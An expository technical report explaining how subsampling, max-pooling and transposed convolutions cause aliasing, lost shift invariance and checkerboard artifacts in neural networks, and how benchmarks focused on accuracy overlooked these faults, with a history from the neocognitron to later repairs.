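# Aliasing, upsampling artifacts and spectral fingerprints: neural network failures that benchmarks missed

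## Background: sampling, aliasing and what a benchmark specifies

Aliasing is a distortion that occurs when the samples of a signal are too far apart to capture its fastest changes. Fast variation in the signal then appears in the samples as slow variation that the signal does not contain. In a film of a moving carriage, for example, the wheels can seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few pictures per second. The standard remedy is to smooth the signal before sampling it.

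Neural networks that handle images and sound also sample signals repeatedly inside their layers. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that most modern image networks left out the low-pass filtering that reduces aliasing. Because of this and related shortcuts, an image classifier may change its answer when the photograph moves by one pixel, and a network that generates images or sound may add regular patterns to its output. Neither fault showed much in the scores that researchers used to compare networks, partly for reasons of signal processing and partly because of what such scores measure.

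### The parts of a convolutional network

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A network could connect every number in the grid to every unit of its first layer, but this would take too many adjustable weights to be practical. The textbook section *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives a figure of a billion for a one-megapixel greyscale photograph and a layer of only 1,000 units. The layer would also have to learn what a cat's whisker looks like separately for each position in the image.

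A convolutional network avoids both problems by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Each sum is one entry in a new grid, the feature map. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 side by side gives large values at vertical edges and zero on flat areas. A layer applies many filters and produces one feature map for each. Training sets the weights by adjusting them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones.

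After each convolution, the network applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each entry separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Without nonlinearities, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution, so there would be no benefit to adding layers.

Most networks also shrink their feature maps on the way from image to answer, which saves computation and lets later filters take in a larger part of the scene. One way is pooling. A window slides over the map, and the layer keeps the largest value in each window (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Another way is to move the filter in hops of more than one pixel, and the length of the hop is the stride. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the size of the result along one axis as

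o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where i is the input size, k the filter size, p the number of zeros added at each edge, s the stride, and the brackets mean rounding down. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2, on a 5 × 5 image with a one-pixel border of zeros, yields a 3 × 3 map. They add an observation on which much of what follows depends. Moving the filter in hops of two gives the same result as moving it one pixel at a time and then throwing away every other output. Stride is therefore subsampling. Max-pooling splits in the same way, as Zhang showed: the layer takes the maximum at every position, then discards most of the maxima.

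Generators work in the opposite direction, raising the resolution of a small grid until it is an image. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that starts with a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its width and height, reaching 256 × 256 pixels after six doublings. Each doubling is an upsampling step. The simplest method copies each value into its new neighbours. A common learned alternative is the transposed convolution, which is equivalent to inserting zeros between the existing values and sliding a filter over the enlarged grid. Many papers call this layer a deconvolution, but Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name because a true deconvolution would undo a convolution, and this layer recovers only the shape of the earlier grid.

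The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone of computer vision alongside vision transformers. Vision transformers are a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

### Frequency, the Nyquist limit and aliasing

Take a single row of pixels and plot the brightness along it. However irregular the curve, a sum of regular waves can reproduce it, each wave with its own frequency, strength and starting point. The Fourier transform finds these waves. For a row with brightness x(n) at pixel n, it computes

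X(f) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πifn)

for each frequency f, and the magnitude of X(f) is the strength of that frequency in the row. The strengths taken together make up the spectrum. In an image the natural unit is cycles per pixel: a wave that repeats every ten pixels has a frequency of 0.1. Clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while fur and wire fences contain strong high ones. A whole image has horizontal and vertical frequencies, and the same reasoning applies along each direction.

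By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Compact discs store 44,100 samples per second, so they can represent tones up to 22,050 cycles per second. An image has one sample per pixel, so its limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel, the frequency of a pattern whose pixels alternate between bright and dark.

Now consider a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel, with brightness cos(2π · 0.4 · n). It lies below the limit, so the row represents it properly. A layer with stride 2 then keeps pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. The new sample number m sits at the old pixel 2m, and its value is cos(2π · 0.8 · m). The wave now runs through 0.8 of a cycle per new sample, which is above the limit of 0.5. Taking away a whole number of turns leaves a cosine unchanged, and m is a whole number, so

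cos(2π · 0.8 · m) = cos(2π · 0.8 · m − 2π · m) = cos(2π · 0.2 · m).

The remaining values are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, and then 1 again. A slow wave of 0.2 cycles per sample has the same values, so no later layer can determine from the samples alone which of the two waves the image contained.

The false wave also moves in the wrong direction, like the carriage wheel that appears to turn backwards. When the image shifts one pixel to the right, a genuine slow wave would move half a new sample to the right. Instead, the kept values become −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, which is the old sequence moved two samples, or four original pixels, to the left.

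Blurring before subsampling prevents most of this aliasing. A simple blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using weights ¼, ½ and ¼. This filter multiplies the strength of a wave with frequency f by (1 + cos 2πf)/2, which is about 0.10 at f = 0.4, so only about a tenth of the fast wave remains to be aliased. A five-pixel filter with weights in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 leaves about a hundredth. Blurring also weakens waves that the coarser grid could have represented. At 0.1 cycles per pixel, the three-pixel filter keeps 90% of the strength and the five-pixel filter keeps 82%. An ideal low-pass filter would remove everything above the new limit (0.25 cycles per old pixel) and leave the rest unchanged, but it would have to be infinitely wide. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show the same process in the spectrum. Subsampling adds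 shifted copies of the spectrum together, and filtering first trims the spectrum so that the copies do not overlap.

Zhang gives an example of max-pooling on the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum over pairs with stride 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one place first gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so half the outputs change from 0 to 1. With a blur between the maximum and the subsampling, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ by only 0.25 at each place.

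Nonlinearities can also cause aliasing, even when no layer reduces the resolution, because they create frequencies that their input did not contain. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, which leaves sharp corners that contain high frequencies. Applying it to a wave of 0.2 cycles per pixel produces components at 0.4 and 0.8, among others. The component at 0.8 is above the Nyquist limit, so it appears as 0.2. Karras and colleagues reduce this aliasing by temporarily raising the resolution, applying the nonlinearity, and filtering the result as they return it to the original resolution.

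Conversely, upsampling by inserting zeros adds high frequencies that the original signal did not contain. Inserting zeros into a flat row of ones gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is the sum of a constant one half and a wave of amplitude one half at the Nyquist limit. The filter that follows has to remove that wave. Karras and colleagues describe ideal upsampling as leaving the underlying signal unchanged and only making room in the spectrum for detail that later layers may add. In a transposed convolution, training sets the filter, and the layer's structure does not guarantee that the filter removes the wave.

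### Invariance and equivariance

Two properties describe how a network should respond when its input moves. Write F for the network, x for the image and *shift* for a movement by some number of pixels. The network is shift-equivariant if

F(shift(x)) = shift(F(x))

and shift-invariant if

F(shift(x)) = F(x)

for every image and every shift. Equivariance means that the output moves along with the input, and invariance that the output stays the same.

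A classifier should be invariant, because its label for a cat should stay the same when the cat moves two pixels to the left. A network that traces the cat's outline should be equivariant, because the outline should move with the cat. A network that turns a labelled plan of a building's front into a photograph should also be equivariant, and this is one of the tasks on which Zhang tested the effect of blurring. Karras and colleagues use a face to explain the requirement for generators. When the head moves, the nose and its pores should move with it.

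A classifier can get shift invariance from equivariant layers by averaging the last feature map over all its positions. Shifting the image only shifts that map, so the average does not change. Convolution with stride 1 is equivariant, apart from effects at the image border, but subsampling breaks equivariance. According to the textbook section *Pooling*, a network with strided layers is exactly invariant only to shifts by a multiple of the product of its strides. Five layers of stride 2 give a product of 32, so invariance is guaranteed for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, but not for a shift of one pixel.

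Pooling does give some tolerance in between. In an example from the same textbook section, a single bright entry moves across a map that a pooling layer has divided into 2 × 2 blocks. The output stays the same while the entry remains inside its block and shifts by one position when the entry crosses into the next. A one-pixel sideways step therefore leaves the output unchanged from half of the starting columns.

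### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples and a rule for turning a system's answers into a score, usually an average. ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 1,000 categories, was long the standard benchmark for image classifiers. Accuracy is the share of the validation images that the network labels correctly. Benchmarks for image generators use other scores, such as FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images.

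Accuracy counts each test photograph once, in one position, so it doesn't measure whether a network gives the same answer when the photograph moves by a pixel. Suppose one network labels 40,000 of the 50,000 photographs correctly and never changes its answer when a photograph moves. Another labels every photograph correctly in 80% of positions, scattered at random, and wrongly in the others. Both score about 80%, but the second network gives the same answer for two randomly chosen positions of a photograph at most 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for two correct answers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two wrong ones).

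This is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for a training procedure that can produce many distinct models with equally good results on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the procedure selects models only by those results, its choice among them is arbitrary, even though they may behave quite differently in use. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) concluded in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, scores on familiar data cannot show which model will do best on unfamiliar data.

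### Ideal, design and revealed specification

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind introduced three terms for describing the gap between what people want from an AI system and what they build. The ideal specification is the description of good behavior that the designers have in mind. The design specification is what they use to build the system, such as the loss. The revealed specification is whatever best describes what the finished system does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) glosses the three as "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

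In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain the difference with the example of a robot that has to carry a mug. Ideally, it moves the mug within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does in a real kitchen. They treat image classification as a case where the formula is a fairly good stand-in for the ideal. Designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, and they train one to make the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled images.

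That substitution loses the requirement that a model's answer stay the same when an image shifts by one pixel. A model that classified *any* image correctly would meet this requirement, because the shifted photograph is also an image and has the same correct label. The requirement is thus part of the ideal specification, even if nobody writes it down. But the training loss only adds up errors on particular images in particular positions, and test accuracy does the same with different images.

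Here, "specification gap" means the difference between what designers want from a system and what their training objective and tests require of it. The term is somewhat broader than "misspecification", which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Alignment of Language Agents* as a designer's mistake in implementing the task. It also covers the tests, and it does not assume that anyone made a mistake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "validation" to mean checking whether a specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. A benchmark that leaves out the same requirements as the training loss is of little use for that check.

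The failures in this report can occur without a system pursuing the wrong goal, which is the subject of much of the literature on specification. Shah and colleagues reserve "goal misgeneralization" for systems that remain competent in a new situation while pursuing something unintended, and they exclude systems that simply break. A classifier that changes its label after a one-pixel shift falls into the excluded group.

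The fault is also architecture-induced: the design of the layers makes it possible or likely whatever the training data. Different photographs would fix a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them because nearly all the cows in its training set stood in meadows, but a layer with stride 2 discards every other value whatever photographs it is trained on. Training still affects how much harm results, since the learned filters may happen to blur, so that little high-frequency content reaches the subsampling step. Zhang measured a trained classifier layer by layer and found that the feature maps followed a shift of the image exactly until the first subsampling step. After that, they did so only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled the required spacing.

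## 1980 to 2015: Convolution is assumed to give shift invariance

For most of the four decades before Zhang's layer-by-layer measurement, researchers assumed that the layers of a convolutional network make it tolerant of shifts. The idea goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a forerunner of modern convolutional networks. It is correct for networks without subsampling. In 1992 four researchers explained why it fails when a system subsamples, but they were writing about wavelets, and neural network designers later removed what little smoothing their layers had.

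### The neocognitron

Most optical character readers of the 1970s needed a separate step to move each character into a standard position. Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same character in two places as two different characters. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) proposed a network without this limitation, modelled on a theory of how the visual cortex combines simple and complex cells.

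The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells in one plane share weights, so together they act like a filter sliding over the image. Each C-cell takes its input from a small patch of S-cells, through fixed weights that are largest at the centre of the patch. If a feature moves slightly, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead, and the C-cell keeps responding. The patches overlap, since the first C-layer has 10 × 10 cells, each connected to a 5 × 5 patch of a 16 × 16 plane. This weighted pooling is close to the textbook remedy of blurring before subsampling, and in a later review Fukushima (2013) calls it a blurring operation.

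Fukushima simulated the network on 16 × 16 pixel images. He showed it the digits 0 to 4, each 20 times at random positions and without labels. Afterwards, each digit activated just one of the 24 cells in the last layer, and he reported that their response was "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all". The network also recognized digits that he had stretched, damaged or covered with noise. With all ten digits, the network worked only if he carefully chose the settings and how he presented the training patterns.

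These tests support tolerance to shifts for a few simple figures on a small grid. The paper shows a handful of examples but doesn't give the number of positions tried or an error rate. Its explanation is also incomplete, because a neighbouring S-cell can take over exactly only if there is one for every position, and the cells in deeper layers are further apart. A digit that moves by one pixel may then fall between two cells. Enough blurring makes this harmless, but Fukushima had no rule for how much to use.

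Later accounts of pooling were more modest. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues described features from a max-pooling layer as "invariant to small shifts and distortions" in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*. LeCun (2009) wrote on a slide that pooling and subsampling build "local invariance to distortions", and LeCun (2010) called average-pooled maps robust to small changes in the location of features. Pooling does provide some such tolerance, but none of these descriptions gives a limit on how much the output can change when the image moves by one pixel.

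Engineers seemed to consider shift invariance a solved problem. In a discussion on Connectionists, a mailing list for neural network researchers, Giles (1996) recalled methods for building invariance to shift, scale and rotation into a network. Jerry Feldman remarked in the same discussion that the difficulty of learning shift invariance was "not a problem in practice", because people obtained it through preprocessing, weight sharing or other techniques. The list was still debating whether a network could *learn* the property. Rolf Würtz suggested a strict test in which a network would be taught shift invariance with a few patterns, then shown new patterns in a single position to see whether it recognized them everywhere. Nobody in these messages suggested giving such a test to networks with built-in weight sharing.

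### The warning from signal processing

*Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) examined how subsampling affects a shifted signal in the wavelet transform, which splits a signal into frequency bands by repeated filtering and subsampling. The standard version stores exactly as many numbers as the signal has samples, which requires sampling the individual bands too coarsely to avoid aliasing. The aliasing errors cancel when a decoder recombines the bands, so wavelets work well for compressing images. A classifier works directly on the subsampled values without recombining the bands, so the errors remain.

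The four took a signal whose three-band transform has a single nonzero value. When they moved the signal one sample to the right, nonzero values spread within and across the bands. They concluded that one "cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling". As with strided layers, the exception is shifts by a multiple of every subsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss later calculated in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that this exception covers one in 3,600 possible shifts for InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier with a total subsampling factor of 60 in each direction.

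Simoncelli and colleagues then defined a weaker property that a system with subsampling can have. A band is *shiftable* if interpolating between the samples kept in that band gives its response at any position, including the discarded ones. This is possible when the samples are close enough together to satisfy the sampling theorem, so shiftability in position amounts to the absence of aliasing.

They also proved that a band is shiftable exactly when the sum of its squared samples stays constant as any signal moves. To check one wavelet band, they moved an irregular signal of 64 samples through all 64 positions and plotted the sum. It varied widely, even though moving a signal does not change the strength of any frequency in it. The remedy was to store more numbers than the signal has samples, which makes the representation less compact.

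### Why a shiftable response survives subsampling

Azulay and Weiss applied this property to networks that end by adding up or averaging their last feature map. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and suppose that the layer keeps only the positions x_i, which lie s pixels apart. The detector is shiftable if there is a fixed function B such that

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) · r(x_i)

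for every position x and every image. Adding up both sides over all positions, and changing the order of the sums on the right, gives

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) · Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K · Σ_i r(x_i).

Ignoring the image borders, the inner sum K is the same for every i, because sliding B along the row does not change its total. The sum on the left does not change when the image moves, since the full response only moves with it. The sum over the kept samples equals the left-hand sum divided by K, so it does not change either. A network can therefore subsample and still give an exactly invariant answer, provided that the map it sums is shiftable.

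Azulay and Weiss describe a detector without this property. It responds only when a feature, such as an eye, is exactly at the centre of its field of view, so its response along a row is a single 1 among zeros. With stride 2, the layer keeps the 1 if the eye is at an even position and discards it if the eye is at an odd one, so the sum is either 1 or 0. Blurring the response with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ before subsampling leaves one value of ½ in the even case and two values of ¼ in the odd case, so the sum is ½ in both cases even though the individual samples still differ.

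Shiftability is sufficient for a steady sum but not necessary. The blurred response here still contains some frequencies above the new limit. The sum is still steady because, with stride 2, only the wave of 0.5 cycles per pixel aliases to a constant, and this blur removes it entirely. The other aliased waves cancel in a plain sum, but they can cause errors if more layers follow.

### Average pooling gives way to max-pooling

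Early convolutional networks used average pooling, which, as Zhang points out, is the same as blurring with equal weights and then subsampling. The blur is weak, since averaging two pixels leaves 31% of the amplitude of a wave at 0.4 cycles per pixel, about three times as much as the three-pixel filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ leaves. Simoncelli and colleagues had used the equal-weight filter, sampled at intervals of its own width, as an example of a system that is not shiftable, because the filter's spectrum extends to arbitrarily high frequencies.

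Even so, average pooling offers some protection that max-pooling lacks. On Zhang's example signal, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, averaging over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted one place, it gives ½, ½, ½, ½. The sum is 2 both times, whereas with max-pooling the shift raises it from 2 to 4.

The protection does not last through a deep network. If the next layer subtracts ½ from each average and applies ReLU, the first set of averages becomes 0, ½, 0, ½, and the second becomes all zeros.

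Max-pooling displaced averaging because it scored better. Scherer, Müller and Behnke (2010), in *Evaluation of Pooling Operations in Convolutional Architectures for Object Recognition*, noted that nobody had yet compared the two with the rest of the network held fixed. They built one network for each of two datasets and changed only the pooling layers. In one version these layers took the maximum of each window. In the other they took the average, multiplied it by a trainable number, added a trainable offset and applied a smooth nonlinearity. (The paper calls this second version "subsampling".)

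The first dataset, NORB, contains pairs of greyscale photographs of toys in five categories, taken from different angles and in different light, with 24,300 pairs for training and as many for testing. Over five training runs from different starting weights, the average test error was 7.32% with average pooling and 5.22% with max-pooling. With standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.52 percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On Caltech-101, a set of 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories and a background category, switching from average pooling to max-pooling reduced the error from 65.9% to 55.6%. Max-pooling networks also learned considerably faster.

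This is good evidence that max-pooling improved accuracy in these networks, but Scherer and colleagues went further and called it "vastly superior for capturing invariances in image-like data". They wrote that the purpose of pooling is to achieve spatial invariance "by reducing the resolution of the feature maps", although lowering the resolution is the step that breaks exact invariance. They tested max-pooling on a version of NORB with displaced objects and cluttered backgrounds, where it reached a record error of 5.6%. Varied positions make the test harder, but each picture was still scored only once, and none of their experiments compared a network's answers to two positions of the same photograph.

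They wrote that small changes to the image, and shifts past the border of a pooling window, "can dramatically change the representation". They therefore tried larger, overlapping windows in which they multiplied each value by a weight before taking the maximum. With weights that decline towards the edge, a feature fades out gradually as it leaves the window. The idea failed when judged by test error. Binomial weights, which declined most steeply, raised the error from 5.56% to 12.15% on NORB and from 52.25% to 73.16% on Caltech-101. The best result for any weighting was 51.95% on Caltech-101, barely better than plain max-pooling.

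Scherer and colleagues tried smoother windows to make the representation steadier, but did not report whether they had this effect. Their results also do not count against blurring in general, because weighting the values inside a maximum, unlike averaging them, does not act as a low-pass filter on the result. Zhang later placed a blur after the maximum and found that accuracy improved. He writes that researchers had until then seen blurring and max-pooling as competing choices, and seldom used anti-aliasing because simply inserting it made networks less accurate.

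In 2014, Mairal and colleagues derived convolutional kernel networks from the requirement of translation invariance. The derivation produced a Gaussian blur as a by-product, but according to Zhang these networks were also little used, and were less accurate than their rivals. Zhang counts five max-pooling layers in VGG, a widely used classifier of the mid-2010s, and one max-pooling layer and four strided convolutions in ResNet, which became popular after it. Neither type of layer includes a blur.

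Choosing designs by accuracy in this way removes any safeguard that lowers accuracy and whose benefit is not scored. Nobody measured stability for the two versions of Scherer and colleagues' networks, so we don't know how much of it the field lost in 2010. The max-pooling version may even have changed its answers less often when an image shifted, since a network that is right more often also gives consistent answers more often.

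### Evidence that was within reach

Anyone with a trained classifier could have tested shift invariance directly, without new data, by running it on each test photograph twice, the second time shifted by one pixel, and counting the changed labels. On ImageNet this would have taken 100,000 runs of the network, far less computation than a single pass through the training images. Simoncelli and colleagues' check would have located the cause. It shifts an image step by step and plots the sum of squares of a feature map before and after each strided layer. The spectrum of a feature map before a strided layer would also have located the cause, because the layer aliases any frequencies above the limit of its coarser output grid.

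These tests seemed unnecessary partly because accuracy kept improving. The 1992 warning had also appeared in a special issue on wavelets, and *The Steerable Pyramid*, a web page on related work, lists the paper with the alternative title "What's Wrong with Orthonormal Wavelets", so a designer of neural networks had little reason to read it as a comment on pooling. In addition, developers commonly trained classifiers on random crops of each photograph, so the same object appeared in many positions. Azulay and Weiss note that one would expect a network to learn invariance from these crops even if its layers did not guarantee it.

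Zhang cites studies of invariance from 2009 and 2015 that transformed images in controlled ways and recorded how a network's internal values or outputs changed. But the reports Azulay and Weiss list, in which small image changes disrupted modern classifiers, all date from 2017 or later.

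## 2016 to 2018: Checkerboard patterns are traced to upsampling layers

The sampling fault in generators was found sooner because it was visible. Many images that neural networks generated in 2015 and 2016 contain a fine grid of lighter and darker pixels, most noticeable in areas of strong color. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) of Google Brain traced this grid to the transposed convolution, the learned upsampling layer that generators commonly used.

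Other researchers had already seen the pattern but attributed it to the loss used in training. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) trained two identical networks to enlarge photographs fourfold. One learned to match the pixels of the original photograph. The other learned to match the feature maps that the original produces in VGG, the classifier with five max-pooling layers. The second network produced sharper edges but also a faint cross-hatch pattern. The networks differed only in their loss, so Johnson and colleagues were right to attribute the difference in output to it. But the comparison could not show what the upsampling layers contributed, because both networks had the same ones.

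The cross-hatching also lowered the network's PSNR and SSIM, two standard scores for how closely an enlarged picture matches the original. Johnson and colleagues gave these scores little weight, because earlier studies had found that they correlate poorly with human judgement.

### Counting the contributions

A transposed convolution multiplies the whole kernel by one value of the small input grid and adds the result to the larger output grid. It then moves along the output by the stride and repeats this with the next value. In one dimension, with kernel size 3 and stride 2, input value i contributes to output positions 2i, 2i + 1 and 2i + 2. The next value's contribution starts at 2i + 2, so the two overlap there. Away from the borders, even positions therefore receive two contributions and odd positions receive one. If all the inputs and weights are 1, the output there is 2, 1, 2, 1 and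 so on.

In an image, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply. Rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The overlap is uneven whenever the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride. A kernel of size 4 with stride 2 gives every position along a row exactly two contributions. (The uneven count is another description of the wave at the Nyquist limit that inserting zeros creates, and later researchers derived the pattern from the spectrum.)

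Generators stack several of these layers. Feeding the row 2, 1, 2, 1 into a second layer of the same kind gives 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels instead of every two. Stacked layers can in principle cancel each other's patterns, but Odena and colleagues found that the layers often compound the patterns, creating artifacts at several scales. A final convolution with stride 1 helps to some extent. For example, a convolution that averages each pixel with its neighbour turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into a constant 1.5, but it turns 3, 2, 3, 1 into 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2, which still repeats every four pixels.

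Strong colors make the grid visible because of the bias, a learned constant that a layer adds to all its outputs. Suppose the bias is b, the weights are all 1, and the input is v throughout some area. The outputs then alternate between b + 2v and b + v, so neighbouring pixels differ by v. The network can produce an average color from the bias alone, with v close to zero, so the grid hardly shows. A bright red is far from the average and needs a large v, which makes the grid visible.

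### Why training leaves the pattern in place

Training sets the weights, so a network could learn to balance the overlap. If the three weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, a flat area of value v produces v · (w₁ + w₃) at even positions and v · w₂ at odd ones. The pattern disappears there if w₁ + w₃ = w₂. *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts* (Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, 2018) gives the general rule that, when weights are grouped by the output positions they reach, every group must have the same sum. Like the 1992 warning about subsampling, this condition was already known in signal processing, where Kiya and others published it for linear filters in 1998.

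A 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2 has four such groups, containing four, two, two and one weights, so three equations must hold at once. The layer also sums the outputs of many kernels, one for each input feature map. Any number of these maps may be active, so each kernel must satisfy the equations separately for the output to be balanced in every case. Odena and colleagues point out that this rules out many filters the network could otherwise use. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, add that an optimization algorithm is unlikely to satisfy such a condition exactly.

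Making the overlap uniform does not remove the problem. With kernel size 4 and stride 2, every output receives two contributions, but even positions use the weights w₁ and w₃ while odd positions use w₂ and w₄, so the two sums can still differ. Odena and colleagues report that networks with uniform overlap often learn kernels that produce similar but milder patterns.

Wojna, Ferrari and colleagues (2017), in *The Devil is in the Decoder*, measured a related fault in networks trained to estimate how far each pixel of a photograph is from the camera. They looked at triplets of adjacent pixels on smooth surfaces where the true depth steadily rises or falls, and counted how often the estimated depth did not. Two networks that differed only in how they upsampled had the same mean relative error, the usual metric for this task, at 0.147. But the network with transposed convolutions got the order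 wrong in 23.1% of horizontal triplets, compared with 14.7% for the network with bilinear interpolation, a fixed method that blends neighbouring values. Since bilinear interpolation also produced these errors, not all of them are checkerboards, but with about 27 million triplets per network, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small errors that alternate from pixel to pixel add little to an average over the whole image, so they barely affected the usual metric.

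### Generators with random weights

Odena and colleagues tested their explanation on a GAN, in which a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. When the generator used transposed convolutions in its last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With a transposed convolution in the last layer only, the four-pixel pattern disappeared and the two-pixel pattern remained. When another upsampling method replaced transposed convolution in every layer, neither pattern was visible. These results agree with the count above, because a two-pixel pattern from the second-to-last layer becomes a four-pixel pattern when the last layer doubles the resolution.

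Odena and colleagues then looked at what the same generators produced before training, with random weights. Both versions with transposed convolutions already showed artifacts, and the third version showed none. No data, loss or discriminator had influenced these generators yet, so none of these is necessary for the pattern. They also suggested that designers could learn a lot about generators this way without the slow process of training them.

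The test is weaker evidence about trained generators, because training changes all the weights and could remove a pattern that came from the random starting weights or introduce one where there was none. The comparison of the three versions after training is better evidence about trained generators. Odena and colleagues also replaced the transposed convolutions in style transfer networks, which repaint a photograph in the manner of a painting, and the checkerboards disappeared there too. Their evidence is example images, not measurements, and they wrote cautiously that the artifacts "appear to be caused by deconvolutions".

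The argument required changing the layers, because the source of a pattern cannot be identified from the image alone. *Mi-Ripple* (2026), a paper on restoring pictures after repeated AI editing, notes that an output's spectrum alone cannot establish whether a regular lattice comes from the generator, resizing or a watermark.

### Repairs and their limits

Odena and colleagues recommended resize-convolution, which enlarges the grid by a fixed rule and then applies an ordinary convolution with stride 1. One such rule, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies each value, so a row containing a, b becomes a, a, b, b. A kernel with weights u, v and w then slides over the enlarged row. In a flat area of value a, every output is (u + v + w) · a, so no choice of weights can produce a checkerboard there.

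Resize-convolution is equivalent to a transposed convolution with the four weights u, u + v, v + w and w. The first and third add up to u + v + w, and so do the second and fourth. This equality rarely results from training, but resize-convolution guarantees it by leaving only three weights free instead of four.

In style transfer, Johnson and colleagues had smoothed images by adding a loss term that penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) reports that this term was no longer needed once networks used resize-convolution and handled image borders differently.

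Odena and colleagues did not consider resize-convolution the final solution. They got their best results with nearest-neighbour interpolation and struggled to make bilinear interpolation work. They suggested that their training settings might have happened to suit nearest-neighbour, or that bilinear might suppress fine detail too strongly. Wojna and colleagues later found only a small difference in a GAN, with an FID of 28.0 for nearest-neighbour and 29.8 for bilinear, which fits the training-settings explanation better.

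Resize-convolution is also slow, because the convolution runs on the enlarged grid. When Sugawara and colleagues enlarged images fourfold, resize-convolution took about 13 times as long as a transposed convolution. They proposed a faster fix that averages the output over a window as wide as the stride. A pattern that repeats at the stride has the same average in every such window, so averaging removes it. This step added about 40% to the running time for the largest images they tried.

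Aitken, Ledig and colleagues (2017), in *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution*, changed only the starting weights. Sub-pixel convolution computes several small feature maps and interleaves their values into a larger one. To double the resolution, it uses four sets of kernels, each of which produces every second pixel in both directions. The contributions never overlap unevenly, but the sets start with different random weights, so neighbouring pixels respond differently to the same input and form a checkerboard. Aitken and colleagues initialized one set at random and copied it to the other three, so the untrained layer gives the same output as a convolution followed by nearest-neighbour interpolation.

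They trained networks to double the resolution of images and tested them on 200 photographs. Networks that started with the copied weights trained faster and had a lower error than those that used ordinary starting weights or resize-convolution. Training can still make the four sets of weights differ, though, and after eight million updates the kernels from all three methods had developed similar patterns. The starting weights alone therefore don't determine whether a trained network produces checkerboard patterns.

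Some designers still avoid the overlap. *SSF-Net* (2026), a network for approximating solutions to physical equations, uses a transposed convolution whose kernel is as wide as its stride, because overlap would give some output pixels more contributions than others. The output has breaks at the borders between blocks, so another convolution mixes values across them.

### Checkerboards from the discriminator

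A generator can also acquire the checkerboard pattern from the discriminator, the network that evaluates its images. During training, the discriminator supplies a gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which each pixel should change. This gradient is computed backwards through the discriminator's layers, and the backward step of a strided convolution is a transposed convolution. If the discriminator's first layer has stride 2 and kernel size 3, even pixels along a row feed into two of its outputs and odd pixels into one, so the gradient has the same uneven overlap as a generated image.

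Odena and colleagues tried this with a generator that was biased neither towards nor against checkerboards. It produced strong two-pixel patterns when the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, and very mild ones when that layer had stride 1. The effect may also explain the result of Johnson and colleagues, since the gradient of their second network passed backwards through the first of VGG's max-pooling layers. Aitken and colleagues, who trained all their networks on a plain pixel-by-pixel error, left this source of checkerboards as an open problem.

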